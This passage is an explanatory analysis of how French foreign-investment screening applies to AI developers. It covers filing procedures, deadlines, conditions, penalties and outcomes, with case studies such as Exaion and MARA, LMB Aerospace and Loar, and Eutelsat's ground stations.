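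On a narrow reading, a general-purpose model isn't intended for a sensitive use. Its developer wants to sell it to as many people as possible, and it is no more intended for the electricity grid than a word processor is. On the Treasury's broader reading, possible future applications are enough, and a capable general-purpose model has many, such as looking for flaws in software, summarising intelligence reports or helping to run a telecoms network. If each of these possibilities counted, the requirement of a link to a sensitive use would exclude almost no serious model developer. The government could have made all AI research sensitive, but it wrote a condition into the decree, so the condition is presumably meant to exclude some of that research.

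The broad reading is also hard to reconcile with the legal certainty that the European Court of Justice required of France in 2000. An investor contesting a refusal could use both arguments. In favor of the broad reading, the government extended screening to research because officials wanted to act before a technology's uses were settled. An American buyer of a leading French model developer would also acquire know-how of obvious military interest, whatever uses the developer intended.

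The Treasury decides case by case. Jeantet reports that the head of its screening office called this approach "all the more important" for AI research, because screening reaches such work early and is based on possible applications. The Treasury probably considers facts similar to those in the sensitivity test: who is trying out the model, whether the company is seeking government customers, and how many competitors could offer the same thing. It will probably find a leading developer's research sensitive. A ten-person company that trains a small model to write marketing copy has a good chance of falling outside the rules.

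The rules may treat a model that a developer already sells differently from one it is still developing. The guidelines reserve the research family for early work, so officials would assess the finished model by whether it provides an essential service. That is hard to show when customers can switch to a competitor within days. The model in development still counts as research, and it has a wider range of possible applications.

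Whether the rules cover a company can also change over time, because coverage depends on the company's activity on the date of the deal. A fund that bought a stake in a developer with only civilian customers does not need retroactive approval if the army later becomes a customer. Start-ups often raise money through convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares. The Direction générale du Trésor applies screening when the conversion into shares becomes certain, not when the investor buys the notes. A fund that lends to a civilian software company may therefore need the minister's approval to convert two years later, if the company has since moved into defence and the conversion would take the fund across a threshold.

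### Asking for a ruling in advance

Before any deal takes place, a company can ask the minister whether its activity is sensitive. An investor can ask too, if the company agrees, and the minister then sends both the answer.

The company must show that there is an investment project, so it can't use the procedure just to get a certificate for its website. Having started negotiations or signed a confidentiality agreement with a possible investor is enough, even if there is no signed deal. The applicant files online, in French, with the same description of the company's activities as in a full application. McDermott reports that the office wants this description to cover each product and service separately and to declare any research and development from the start. For an AI company, that means explaining what each model does, who uses it and what the research team is working on.

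The minister has two months to reply, not counting time spent waiting for missing documents, and silence does not count as clearance. If the minister rules that the activity is not sensitive, a foreign investor can go ahead without approval, provided that neither the law nor the company's activities change before the deal. That condition matters for a young AI company, which may change its product and customers several times a year. The ruling covers only the activity. Jeantet notes that the parties can't use it to find out whether several funds investing together would count as acting in concert.

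The French Treasury reports that it gave 49 such rulings in 2024 and found in 73% of them that the activity did not require screening. Companies with plainly military work have no reason to ask, so this figure is a poor guide to how often AI companies fall outside the rules, but it does show that asking can be useful.

Even so, few ask for a ruling. Requests fell from 61 in 2024 to 30 in 2025, while full applications rose from 327 to 384, Gide reports. A likely reason, which Jeantet gave in 2023, is that the minister must say whether a deal falls under the rules within 30 business days (about six weeks) of a full application, but has two months to issue a ruling. An investor with a deal in hand therefore has little reason to ask for a ruling first. Many apply just in case. Dechert estimates that about half of 2024 filings fell outside the rules or were withdrawn, and links this to precautionary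 applications.

The ruling makes more sense for a company that is just beginning to look for investors, since the company can then tell all of them from the start whether they will need approval. Investors and companies can also email the screening office to discuss a complicated deal informally before filing, though what officials say at that stage does not bind the minister.

### Hiring the staff or licensing the model

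A French AI company can lose most of what makes it valuable without selling any shares. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an American AI start-up, and paid to license its models, but did not buy the company. If a foreign group made the same deal with a French company, screening could cover the licence more easily than the hiring.

The code covers the purchase of "all or part" of a branch of business, and the Treasury interprets "part" generously. The guidelines give these examples, subject to a case-by-case assessment:

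- a portfolio of sensitive contracts;
- a significant number of the intellectual property rights that the business needs in order to operate;
- a patent, or a licence to use a patent, whether exclusive or not;
- the equipment and machines that the business runs on.

Just one of these can be enough if the sensitive activity can't continue without it. A foreign company that licenses a French firm's key patent may therefore need approval. This includes European companies, which are exempt only from the voting-rights thresholds.

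But most of an AI company's value lies outside its patents, in its code, its unpublished know-how and its model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training). Developers tend to keep these secret or protect them by copyright. The guidelines do not mention weights. An exclusive licence that let a foreign buyer run and modify the model, and stopped the French company from selling it to anyone else, would look very much like the purchase of part of a business. A foreign customer who pays a monthly fee to use the model surely does not acquire part of a business, since French developers could hardly export if every such subscription needed approval. The guidelines don't show where between these two cases the need for approval begins. And if a developer publishes its weights for anyone to download, a foreign rival can obtain them without any transaction for the minister to examine.

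The rules are even harder to apply to hiring. Employees are not among the Treasury's examples, and French courts define a branch of business as a set of elements that can operate on its own. Ten researchers who resign and join an American competitor take their knowledge with them, but they do not transfer such a set. The competitor can open a laboratory in Paris to employ them, since new sites need no approval. If it also took over the team's computers, contracts and code, the Treasury could argue that the arrangement amounted to buying the business, but the screening rules give the minister no obvious way to intervene when it takes only the people. The minister can require an approved investor to keep know-how in France, but that condition does not bind a competitor that never invested.

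## How an investment is reviewed

In the earlier example, an American fund wants to go from 8% to 12% of the votes in a French company that develops AI for electricity grids and is listed only on Nasdaq. The fund must notify the economy ministry before it crosses 10%. In about two weeks, it will either be free to buy or have to file a full application, which can take well over three months.

### The fast-track notification

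The investor, not the French company, has to file. Any person or entity in the fund's chain of control can file on behalf of the rest, and so can a lawyer with a written mandate. The notification goes by email to the Treasury's screening office and must be in French. If it arrives after 5 p.m. in Paris, usually 11 a.m. in New York, the office registers it on the next business day.

Under the July 2025 guidelines from the Direction générale du Trésor, the fund has to set out

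- the votes it holds now and expects to hold afterwards, with any securities or agreements that could give it more;
- the information that French law requires large shareholders of listed companies to give the market regulator;
- its reasons for the purchase and its strategy in France, the EU and the company's sector, with examples of past deals and how long it keeps its investments;
- the company's activities, markets and main customers;
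- its own identity, its ownership chart and the people or entities in the chain of control who took or approved the decision to invest.

The August 2026 texts add disclosures to this list, according to Goubeaux and colleagues, who do not name them. An investor who uses the 2025 guidelines as a checklist could therefore send an incomplete file. The review period then pauses from the day the office asks for the missing information until the investor supplies it.

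A fund that buys a company's shares on the open market may not know the company's main customers. The guidelines address this only for full applications, such as those from hostile bidders. In those cases, the investor supplies what it has or could lawfully obtain, and the office can ask the company for the rest without passing the answers on to the investor.

The minister has ten business days (*dix jours ouvrés*) to object, which is normally two weeks because weekends and French public holidays don't count. Some reports shortened this to "ten days". If the minister doesn't object, the fund is automatically exempt from applying for approval and can cross 10%. The exemption doesn't establish that the company's work falls outside the rules, since officials may have considered the research sensitive but had no concerns about the fund.

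The guidelines set no expiry date for the exemption. It is based on the facts and the law at the time the fund filed, so a fund that waits a year to buy, or gets a new owner before buying, can't safely rely on it. Any time limit in Article R. 151-5 of the code, which governs the notification, would override the guidelines.

If the minister objects, the fund receives a letter and must file a full application before it crosses 10%. The guidelines list no criteria for objecting, so objections are hard to predict.

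### The full review

The deadlines for a full application start when the fund files it, so time spent on the notification doesn't count. The fund files through an online platform and has to describe itself, the company and the transaction in much more detail than in the notification. The Direction générale du Trésor considers a file incomplete if it names a few customers without explaining what the company does for them. The fund must identify its managers and whoever controls them. It does not have to name everyone who has put money into it, but the office can ask for those names at any time. If several foreign funds in the same deal need approval, each must file separately.

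The review has up to two phases. Under Article R151-6 of the French Monetary and Financial Code, the minister has 30 business days to tell the investor that the deal is outside the rules, that it has unconditional approval, or that it needs further examination. A further examination lasts up to 45 business days from the day the investor receives the decision to open it. Together, the two phases can last up to 75 business days, or about fifteen weeks.

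Requests for information pause the deadline in the first phase but not in the second. Officials therefore have good reason to ask questions early, and slow answers mainly delay the investor's own review. The Treasury consults the ministries that know the sector. It can demand any information it needs, and neither the investor nor the company can refuse on grounds of business secrecy. Consultation with other EU countries does not change the French deadlines.

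In the full review, an application counts as refused if the deadline passes without an answer. Claire Cheremetinski, the Treasury's deputy director general, said at a February 2026 hearing recorded by the Assemblée nationale that this implied refusal gives the investor a decision to challenge in court. She said the office never lets the first deadline pass without an answer. In rare cases, it needs more than 45 business days for the second phase, so it tells the investor that the deadline has expired and continues the review. The investor may still get an approval later, despite the implied refusal.

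Most conditional approvals come before the 75-business-day limit. The Direction générale du Trésor (2025) reported that they came an average of 19 business days before the limit, or about eleven weeks after filing. For companies in financial difficulty, the average was 20 business days. These averages presumably exclude days when the clock was stopped, so the actual wait would be longer.

### Four possible outcomes

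| Outcome | When it can come | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | First phase | The investor, the transaction or the activity does not meet the conditions for screening |
| Approval | Either phase | The investor can go ahead without conditions |
| Approval with conditions | Second phase | The investor can go ahead but must keep to the minister's terms |
| Refusal | Second phase, or by silence in either | The investor can't make the investment |

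A deal can be ruled out of scope even if the company does highly sensitive research, for example because the buyer is entirely French or the stake is too small to require review.

An approval has no fixed expiry date, but it lapses if the investor does not complete the deal within a "reasonable" time and without changes that would undermine the review. After completion, the investor has two months to report the date, the price paid, the new split of the capital and any change in the chain of ownership.

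The minister must refuse an investment if attaching conditions would not be enough to protect public order, public security or national defence. The minister may consider the investor's links with a foreign government when judging this. The guidelines interpret these links broadly to include state shareholdings, subsidies and loans, a government's power to appoint managers, and laws that oblige the investor to hand over information. A privately owned buyer of an AI company could therefore still raise concern if its home government can demand its data.

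The minister may also refuse an investment if officials have serious grounds to suspect that the investor is likely to commit certain crimes, including money laundering, corruption, terrorism and tax fraud, or if the investor has a final conviction for such a crime in the past five years. The same applies if the minister has fined the investor under the screening rules in that period, or if the investor has seriously and persistently ignored orders.

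Every express refusal must give reasons. Job losses and a low price are not on the list of grounds.

### What the minister can ask for

The code allows conditions for four main purposes: keeping the sensitive activity safe and running in France, keeping its know-how there, adapting how the company is governed, and keeping the state informed. Each condition must be proportionate to the risk. For the AI company in the example, the minister might require any of the following:

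- **Research and data in France.** The company keeps its research team, code and model weights in the country and protects them from foreign laws that could interfere with its work.
- **Limits on access.** The investor receives financial reports but no technical information. In defence cases, officials can require the company to store sensitive data on a physically separate network that shareholders cannot reach.
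- **Continuity of supply.** The company goes on serving sensitive customers on comparable terms. Benoît Laroche de Roussane of the DGA told the inquiry that one aerospace buyer would have to do so for 12 to 18 months if it changed direction, because customers would need that long to test a replacement.
- **Governance.** The investor accepts limits on how it uses its votes or on whom it can place on the board.
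- **Disposal.** The investor sells some of the shares it has acquired, or the company's sensitive business, to a buyer the minister approves.

The code sets out only general types of conditions, and officials write the details for each deal. A fund with a 12% stake and no board seat would probably face lighter conditions than a foreign group buying the whole company. It would also have less power to make the company comply. The fund could promise not to ask for the source code, but it couldn't guarantee on its own that the laboratory would stay in Paris.

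The investor can comment on the draft conditions. The final terms go into a letter of conditions, and the minister names the person or entity in the chain of control that is responsible for complying with them. That person or entity must have the power, staff and money to comply, which in practice rules out a shell company set up for the deal.

Conditions can also require one of the French company's senior managers to serve as an "operational contact point" for the ministries. This manager may need a security clearance. Only the investor is liable for a breach.

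### Checking that the investor complies

Conditions last from a few years to as long as the investor keeps the stake. The Treasury always asks for a yearly report on how the conditions are working, according to Cheremetinski. Officials can also demand documents and visit the company's premises, after giving notice. The DGA inspects defence companies, the health ministry inspects health companies, and SISSE, the economy ministry's economic security service, covers the rest of industry.

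For an AI company, officials might check who can enter a laboratory or access a server. Verifying that nobody has copied a model is much harder, because copying leaves the original in place. The DGA was monitoring 277 letters of conditions in February 2026, so officials must rely heavily on what companies report.

An investor can ask for new terms if the company's economic or regulatory situation changes in a way nobody could have foreseen, if the ownership changes, or if the letter provides for a review. The minister has 45 business days to answer, and silence again means refusal. The investor must keep to the old terms in the meantime.

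The minister has less freedom to revise the terms. The code allows it when the ownership changes or the letter provides for it, but not merely because the technology has become more important. If a small model developer makes a breakthrough two years after a deal, the minister may be unable to tighten the conditions. Officials who approve an investment in AI research would do well to include a review clause in the letter.

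### Penalties and appeals

Any contract that carries out an investment without the required approval is void. This rule is hard to apply when a fund buys shares on a stock exchange, because the fund can't identify the thousands of sellers. The minister's power to order the investor to undo the purchase at its own expense is likely to matter more in that case, because the fund can comply by selling the shares.

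The minister can instead order the investor to apply late for approval or to change the investment. An investor that disobeys may have to pay up to €50,000 a day. If national interests are at risk, the minister can also suspend the voting rights attached to the unapproved shares, block their dividends, restrict the use of sensitive assets, or appoint a trustee, paid by the company, who can veto the company's decisions.

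If an investor breaches the conditions of an approval, the minister can withdraw it, set a deadline for compliance, or impose substitute obligations, which can include selling the sensitive business.

Fines can come on top of these orders. For a company, the maximum is the highest of three amounts:

- twice the value of the unlawful investment;
- 10% of the annual turnover of the business that carries out the sensitive activity;
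- €5 million, or €1 million if the investor is an individual.

If the fund paid €80 million for its extra shares without notifying the ministry, it could face a fine of up to €160 million. The fine must be proportionate to the seriousness of the breach, and officials consider the investor's conduct.

Investing without approval can also be a crime under the customs code, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of one to two times the sum involved. Prosecution requires a complaint from the minister and has a six-year time limit. The minister's own powers have no fixed time limit, but the minister must impose any fine within a reasonable time.

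Before imposing an order or a fine, the minister must normally give the investor 15 days to respond. In an emergency, *Article R151-11 of the French Monetary and Financial Code* allows the minister to shorten this period to five working days for orders.

An investor can contest a decision within two months, either by asking the minister to reconsider or by going to court. If the minister doesn't reply to the request within two months, it counts as rejected, and the investor can then sue. Cases about approvals go to the administrative court for the area where the French company has its registered office, so the Paris court hears them only when the company is based in its area.

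These penalties are rarely used. Cheremetinski told the inquiry that she had never handled a sanctions case in her post. She considers sanctions a sign that the conditions have failed, and prefers to settle problems by talking to the investor. An investor may reasonably conclude that an honest mistake will lead to a late filing rather than a fine of twice its investment.

### A 12% purchase on Nasdaq, day by day

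The fund holds 8 million of the French company's 100 million votes and files its notification on Monday 11 January 2027. In the table, the filing day is day 0, which is the cautious way to count.

| Date | Business day | At the ministry | What the fund can do on Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 11 January | 0 | The notification arrives before 5 p.m. | Buy up to 2 million shares, reaching exactly 10% |
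| Tue 12 January | 1 | The office checks that the file is complete | The same |
| Wed 13 to Fri 15 January | 2 to 4 | The office can consult other ministries | The same |
| Mon 18 to Fri 22 January | 5 to 9 | The minister can still object or ask for more information | The same |
| Mon 25 January | 10 | Last day to object | The same |
| Tue 26 January | – | The exemption is in force | Buy the other 2 million shares, crossing 10% |

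The fund can buy during the wait until it holds 10%, because it crosses the threshold only above that level. Stopping slightly below 10% would be wiser, since at exactly 10% a small fall in the company's total votes would push the fund over.

A question from the office can delay this timetable. For example, if officials ask for a missing customer list on Thursday 14 January and the fund supplies it the following Tuesday, the last day to object moves to about 28 January.

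An objection adds far more time. Suppose the minister objects on 25 January and the fund takes two weeks to prepare a full application, filing it on 8 February. The first phase can then last until 22 March. If the minister opens a second phase that day, it can run until 27 May, because Easter Monday, Ascension Day and Whit Monday don't count. Any questions in the first phase would push the date back further.

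If the shares trade heavily, the fund could buy all 4 million in a few days. By late May the price may have doubled, or another investor may have taken the stake. So a fund with a good reason to buy quickly has a reason not to file, and a trade on Nasdaq can go through without a French official releasing the shares.

### Purchases the office never hears about

The office usually learns of an investment from the investor. Cheremetinski acknowledged at the hearing that some deals go unreported. Officials may find out later if the DGA notices that a defence supplier has a new foreign owner, another part of the economy ministry alerts them, or the company realises its mistake. The Treasury regularises five to ten such deals a year, but the number it misses is unknown.

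The DGA makes nearly 900 visits a year to defence suppliers, about one per company every five years. An AI company without military customers is unlikely to get such visits, and a 12% shareholder is easier to overlook than a new owner. Jolivet and de Lépinau proposed in 2025 that France adopt powers modelled on Britain's to intervene after a deal, but Dechert expects no legislation soon.

An investor that comes forward after a purchase can still apply for approval. Officials then judge the deal by the law and the facts at the time of the purchase. Approval removes the risk that the contract is void, but the minister can still impose a fine.

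Late applications may also be the only practical answer when an investor crosses 10% without buying anything. If the founders sell shares that carried double votes, the fund's percentage of the votes rises, perhaps before it knows about the sale and too late for it to give advance notice. The guidelines explain how to count the votes but not what a shareholder should do then. A fund with 9.5% could notify early. If it has already crossed, it can contact the office at once or sell enough shares to go back below 10%. Selling requires no filing and, although it would not erase the earlier crossing, it would make it much harder to argue that the fund was seeking influence over the company.

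## What the controls have caught

The screening office received 418 filings in 2025, up from 392 in 2024 and 105 in 2014, according to Lê Horovitz and Ghedira's *M&A and Foreign Investment Control* (2026) and Gide's analysis of the 2025 figures. Claire Cheremetinski of the Treasury attributed the growth partly to the longer list of sensitive activities, in the hearing published as the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d'enquête sur la prédation des capacités productives françaises* (2026). Refusals are still rare. Only four of the 418 filings used the fast-track notification, which the August 2026 decree has since extended to more companies.

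### More applications, fewer conditions

The figures for 2023 and 2024 below come from the French Treasury, and those for 2025 from Gide.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings of all kinds | 309 | 392 | 418 |
| Share of decided applications that needed approval | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Share of approvals with conditions | 44% | 54% | 49% |
| Approvals for critical-technology research alone | 14% | 14% | 11% |
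| Approvals for companies with several kinds of sensitive activity | 22% | 22% | 29% |
| Non-European investors | 69% | 65% | 67% |
| Financial investors, such as private-equity funds | 43% | 44% | 50% |

The minister decided 323 applications in 2025 and found that 167 of the deals needed approval. About 82 of those were approved with conditions, down from 99 the year before. Investors filed 384 applications, up 17%. Precautionary filing may explain part of why applications rose while conditional approvals fell. France still attaches conditions far more often than its neighbours do. Across the EU, the share of decisions with conditions was 9% in 2025.

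Critical-technology research fell from 14% to 11% of approvals, or from roughly 25 deals to 18, but this may not mean that screening is focusing less on AI. A company that does such research and also supplies the army counts as mixed, and the mixed group grew by more than the research group shrank. The French Treasury counted 44 screened deals involving critical-technology research in 2024, up from 27 in 2021. The 2024 count is well above the 25 or so deals in the research category that year, presumably because it includes mixed companies.

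The minister also imposed conditions on research deals more often than on others. They applied to 27 of the 44 research deals, or 61%, and were mainly meant to keep the research funded and stop the know-how and intellectual property from leaving.

### Four notifications a year

Investors sent the office four fast-track notifications in 2024 and four in 2025, according to Gide. That is about 1% of all filings, although the fast-track rule already covered every French company that had a sensitive activity and was listed on a European regulated market.

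The decree would add roughly one notification every five years if about 400 French companies have shares on European regulated markets and it covers 20 more, listed either only outside Europe or on both Euronext Growth and an exchange outside Europe. Both company numbers are assumptions chosen to show the scale, not official counts. Four notifications a year from 400 companies is one per hundred companies. The estimate applies that rate to the 20 newly covered companies, assuming that they have sensitive activities as often as the others and that investors cross 10% in them at the same rate.

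That rate may be too low. Companies listed in New York are often young, need money frequently and have mostly American shareholders. If there were 40 companies instead of 20, and investors crossed the threshold five times as often, the decree would add two notifications a year. Even then, fast-track notifications would make up less than 2% of filings.

The number of notifications is a poor measure of the rule's effect. A fund that stops at 9.9% to avoid notifying the ministry doesn't appear in the statistics, even though a government worried about foreign influence would count the smaller stake as a success. Investors who don't know about the rule don't appear either.

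The Treasury's figures for 2025 end before the decree took effect, so the 2026 figures will be the first that can reflect the wider rule. Cheremetinski told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that the ministry does not publish individual decisions because they contain business secrets and sometimes defence secrets. An objection to a purchase on Nasdaq would normally become public only if the investor or the company disclosed it or somebody leaked it.

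### Refusals, withdrawals and AI cases

The minister refused six investments from 2022 to 2024, compared with 182 approvals in 2024 alone. The French Treasury says the minister refused all six because no set of conditions would have protected national interests, but it does not name the deals. Dechert identifies one of them as the American group Flowserve's purchase of the valve makers Velan and Segault. Lê Horovitz and Ghedira also include the American company Teledyne's bid for Photonis, a maker of night-vision components, but the government blocked that bid in 2020, before that period.

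Six also understates the number of deals that screening stopped. It leaves out applications that investors withdrew during the review, according to a footnote in the Direction générale du Trésor's *Publication du rapport annuel sur le contrôle IEF en 2024* (2025). Some investors withdrew just before the minister could refuse, and others when they saw that they would struggle to meet the conditions. Either kind of withdrawal has much the same result as a refusal, but the investor gets no written reasons to challenge in court.

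The number of withdrawals can't be worked out from the totals. Investors filed 61 more applications in 2025 than the minister ruled on, but some of those were presumably still under review at the end of the year.

AI cases are just as hard to count. Biotechnology, cybersecurity and semiconductors had the most screened research deals in 2024. If each of the 44 deals belonged to only one technology, AI accounted for at most 11, because each of those three fields had at least as many. The true number could be much lower. But an AI company that supplies the army or hosts sensitive data may appear under another heading, and a cybersecurity company may well do AI research.

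Officials consider AI important despite the small number. In the economic security doctrine it published on 24 September 2026, the government named AI among the technologies France should keep under its control and promised more attention to start-ups that could become strategic, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Bercy resserre les garde-fous autour des technologies stratégiques*.

A few members of parliament can see more than the public. Since 2019 the chairs of the finance and economic affairs committees and the finance committees' general rapporteurs have received a more detailed annual report and can inspect the ministry's files. Aurélie Trouvé, the inquiry's rapporteur, said that nobody inspected the files until she did about five years later, as an opposition deputy chairing the economic affairs committee.

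### Exaion and MARA

The contested deal closest to AI concerned computing power. On 11 August 2025, a subsidiary of the state-owned electricity company EDF agreed to let MARA, a Florida-based bitcoin miner, take 64% of Exaion. According to EDF, Exaion runs data centres for high-performance computing and provides secure cloud services and infrastructure for AI. Bloomberg's *France Clears Sale of EDF Data Center Unit to Bitcoin Miner MARA* (2026) reports a price of $168 million.

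MARA needed approval because it was taking control of a French company. The voting-rights thresholds played no part, so the August 2026 decree would not have affected this case.

In October 2025, centrist deputy Philippe Latombe set out the main objections to the sale in the Assemblée nationale's *Cession d'Exaion par EDF*. He noted that MARA's stake was due to rise to 75% and that American law applies to American companies' operations abroad. Exaion's cloud handled sensitive data, and its cryptocurrency technology could support payment systems that France ran independently. Data centres that can quickly raise or lower their electricity use also help stabilise the grid, and Latombe did not want an American company to control that capacity.

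Sébastien Martin, the junior minister for industry, replied that Exaion did not mine bitcoin and that its longer-term aim was to design small, flexible data centres for AI. He said officials were examining how sensitive the company's data was. The law covers that concern most directly, since storing sensitive data is a listed activity. The argument about the grid depended more on what Exaion might build later.

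By November the dispute had reached the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu. Éric Ciotti, leader of a right-wing party allied with the National Rally, accused the government of selling off a national asset. Lecornu answered that Exaion was "not for sale" because the deal was a capital increase and EDF would remain a shareholder, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Avenir d'Exaion*. In a capital increase, the investor pays the company for new shares. That matters to Exaion's finances but makes little difference to screening, because MARA would control the company whether it bought new shares or existing ones.

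Lecornu also argued that Exaion needed capital from elsewhere because the government wanted EDF to spend its funds on nuclear power. He said Europe's shortage of capital left French companies dependent on investors from America, China and the Gulf. He warned that officials had sometimes thought a company was critical to defence, then found on closer inspection that it wasn't.

The Treasury's approval became known on 27 January 2026, when *French Treasury approves MARA's acquisition of Exaion, EDF non-compete* (Harper, 2026) described an authorisation letter that the French news service The Big Whale had seen. The Treasury left in place a clause that barred EDF, France's state-owned power company, from high-performance computing, AI and bitcoin mining for two years after the sale, except as a supplier of electricity.

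Senator Dany Wattebled, who had read the conditions, called them minimal in Souveraine Tech. He feared that MARA would put its cryptocurrency business ahead of balancing the grid. *Exclusive. Xavier Niel to save the Mara-Exaion deal?* (Raymond, 2026) reported on 11 February that the French presidency had then turned to Niel, a telecoms billionaire, to calm the dispute.

MARA completed the purchase on 20 February. Bloomberg reported that the government had approved it on condition that a French investor take a stake. That investor was NJJ, Niel's investment company, which agreed to buy 10% of MARA's French subsidiary. Since the subsidiary owns 64% of Exaion, NJJ's indirect share of Exaion is only 6.4%.

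The board gives French shareholders more influence than this percentage suggests. MARA appoints three directors, EDF three and NJJ one, and Exaion's chief executive and co-founder also has a seat. If the chief executive and co-founder are the same person, the board has eight members and the two French shareholders choose half of them. MARA owns a majority of the company but can't win a board vote with its directors alone. Lê Horovitz and Ghedira describe the board as dominated by French investors, which slightly overstates French influence if EDF and NJJ choose only half its members.

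The order of events leaves it unclear whether Niel's stake was a condition of the approval. If the approval that leaked in January was final, his stake came afterwards, as a political addition. Lê Horovitz and Ghedira instead date the approval to 20 February and treat his stake as central to the conditions. This matters because the minister can fine an investor for breaching a screening condition, but a promise made outside the procedure may carry no such penalty.

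The conditions are confidential. Roland Lescure, the economy minister, called them "extremely strict" in the Assemblée nationale's *Investissements étrangers en France*, five days after the deal closed. Wattebled had read them, or at least the January version, and thought the opposite. The non-compete clause gives Wattebled's view some support, because EDF would be an obvious company to build a replacement if MARA neglected Exaion, and the clause barred it from doing so for two years. But the clause binds only EDF, so other French cloud companies can still compete.

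### LMB Aerospace and Loar

LMB Aerospace, which makes fans for Rafale jets, belonged to the French investment company Tikehau Capital. In late 2024, Tikehau told the DGA, the arms procurement agency, that it wanted to sell LMB and that the large French defence manufacturers were not interested. Two bidders remained, and the American group Loar made the better offer.

The price worried several deputies. Trouvé put it at twenty times LMB's annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and Cheremetinski at about eighteen. Comparable companies often sell for ten to fifteen times earnings on that measure. Trouvé took the high price as a sign that the buyer wanted French know-how. Benoît Laroche de Roussane of the DGA replied that a buyer who plans to open up new markets will pay more.

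A second worry was ITAR, the American arms-export rules that can require US permission to re-export a product developed with American technical help. If they applied to a part of the Rafale, the US government could have a say in France's sales of the aircraft. Laroche de Roussane told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that the rules apply to products, not whole companies, and that French engineers had designed LMB's fans without American help. The sale therefore did not bring the Rafale under ITAR. The risk lay in future products, and a chapter of the conditions requires LMB to keep its sensitive technology separate from anything the rules cover.

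The state also took a golden share, a single share with special rights. The DGA had considered asking the public investment bank, Bpifrance, to buy a stake, but Cheremetinski argued that a minority holding would have given the state less power. The golden share allows the state to

- send an observer, without a vote, to meetings of LMB's governing bodies;
- accept or reject anyone who wants to buy shares in LMB;
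- suspend the voting rights of a controlling owner that took over in breach of the screening rules;
- block the transfer of sensitive activities, or of shares in LMB's French subsidiaries, to anyone else.

As a further check on military work, a DGA official sits on a security committee and can veto decisions to stop, sell or move the work, or to combine it with other parts of Loar's group.

Critics still thought the terms too weak. In a written question published by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy argued that the golden share does not rule out transfers of technology, and asked the government to name LMB and Exaion in the list of strategic sectors. Naming them would have achieved little, because the list covers activities and the government had already screened both deals. The point about technology is stronger, because LMB owns no patents. Laroche de Roussane said its skill lies in making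 fans work in aircraft that fly fast and high and turn at up to nine times the force of gravity. A veto can stop Loar from moving a production line, but it does much less to stop an engineer from explaining to American colleagues how the line works, and the same difficulty would arise with an AI laboratory.

Trouvé asked what would stop the Trump administration from ignoring the agreement. Laroche de Roussane answered that the administration was not a party to it and, more importantly, that the factory would remain in France, where the state could requisition it in an emergency. That protects the supply of fans fairly well but does not keep the know-how secret.

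Other deputies objected to how they had learned of the sale. Émilie Bonnivard said that Loar had announced the French approval in the United States on 26 December 2025, weeks before the French press reported it. She also said that deputies later received partly redacted documents. Lê Horovitz and Ghedira, however, date the approval to 28 January 2026. Cheremetinski confirmed that the review had overrun its second phase.

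Laroche de Roussane pointed to early signs that Loar would keep its word. The group has a head office of about ten people and generally lets the companies it buys run themselves. It also had an initial plan to expand LMB's factory in Rodez and hire more staff in France.

### Segault, Velan and Flowserve

In 2023, France refused to let Flowserve buy Velan, a Canadian valve manufacturer with two French subsidiaries. The subsidiaries, Segault and Velan's own French company, make valves for French nuclear submarines and reactors. After the refusal, Flowserve gave up the purchase of the whole Canadian group.

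The case shows that a French refusal can stop a deal between two foreign companies. An American company wanted to buy a Canadian one whose business was mostly outside France. But the buyer would also have gained control of the Canadian company's French subsidiaries, so the deal needed the minister's approval. Buyers can sometimes save such a deal by excluding the French business.

The ministry did not publish its reasons. The obvious concern is that an American owner, or American export law, could have interrupted the supply of parts that France needs for its nuclear deterrent. In 2025 Velan sold the two French companies to Framatome, the reactor builder that EDF controls.

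### A refusal for a Swedish buyer

In January 2026 the minister refused a deal with a European investor. The satellite operator Eutelsat wanted to sell a majority stake in its ground stations to a fund managed by the Swedish firm EQT, for about €550 million. Eutelsat planned to use the money to reduce its debts and refinance OneWeb, its network of more than 600 low-orbit satellites, which competes with Elon Musk's Starlink.

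The ground stations connect the satellites to networks on Earth, for civilian and military customers. Eutelsat also has a ten-year agreement with the French army worth up to €1 billion. According to Lê Horovitz and Ghedira, the government said that it had refused the sale because the activity was critical, and that it had no complaint about the buyer.

Eutelsat lost the €550 million, and its share price fell. But on 11 February it announced about €1 billion in export-credit financing, backed by a French state guarantee, for 340 new satellites. The state was Eutelsat's largest shareholder, with nearly 30%, so the government was deciding on a sale by a company it partly owned.

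### When France refuses and when it attaches conditions

These deals became public because a company announced them or politicians objected, so they may not be typical. But some of the differences between them help explain the decisions.

| Target | Buyer | Decision | French influence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaion | MARA (United States) | Approved with conditions | EDF and NJJ choose four directors |
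| LMB Aerospace | Loar (United States) | Approved with conditions | Golden share and a veto over military work |
| Biogaran, a maker of generic medicines | BC Partners (United Kingdom) | Approved with conditions | Bpifrance holds 15% and a board seat |
| Segault and Velan's French company | Flowserve (United States) | Refused | Framatome now owns both |
| Eutelsat's ground stations | EQT (Sweden) | Refused | Eutelsat keeps the stations |

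The buyer's nationality did not decide the outcome. American companies won approval for Exaion and LMB, while the minister turned a Swedish fund away.

How easily France could replace the company seems to matter more. Loar must guarantee 12 to 18 months of continued supply, which would give LMB's customers time to switch to Safran, one of the largest French aerospace groups, which also makes fans. A similar period would not have been long enough for Eutelsat to rebuild its ground network while the army waited. Valves for a nuclear submarine are probably also hard to replace, although the ministry has not explained that refusal.

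The cases also differ in whether French money was available, a factor officials discuss less. Refusing a foreign investor is easier when a French one can pay instead. Eutelsat had the state behind it, and a subsidiary of EDF later bought the valve makers. The government had already decided that EDF should spend its money on things other than Exaion. Lescure said no French or European buyer had come forward for LMB. Bonnivard had read that two French companies might be interested, but Cheremetinski had no information about them. The lack of another buyer can't justify approving a deal that endangers national security, but it gives officials a strong reason to look for conditions that would make the risk acceptable.

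Those conditions used to be mostly promises from the investor, but in several recent cases the government has added a French shareholder, a board seat or a golden share. It did this first with Opella, the maker of the painkiller Doliprane, which Sanofi sold to the American fund CD&R in 2025. Bpifrance took a minority stake and a board seat under an agreement that the state, Sanofi and the fund reached before the formal screening began.

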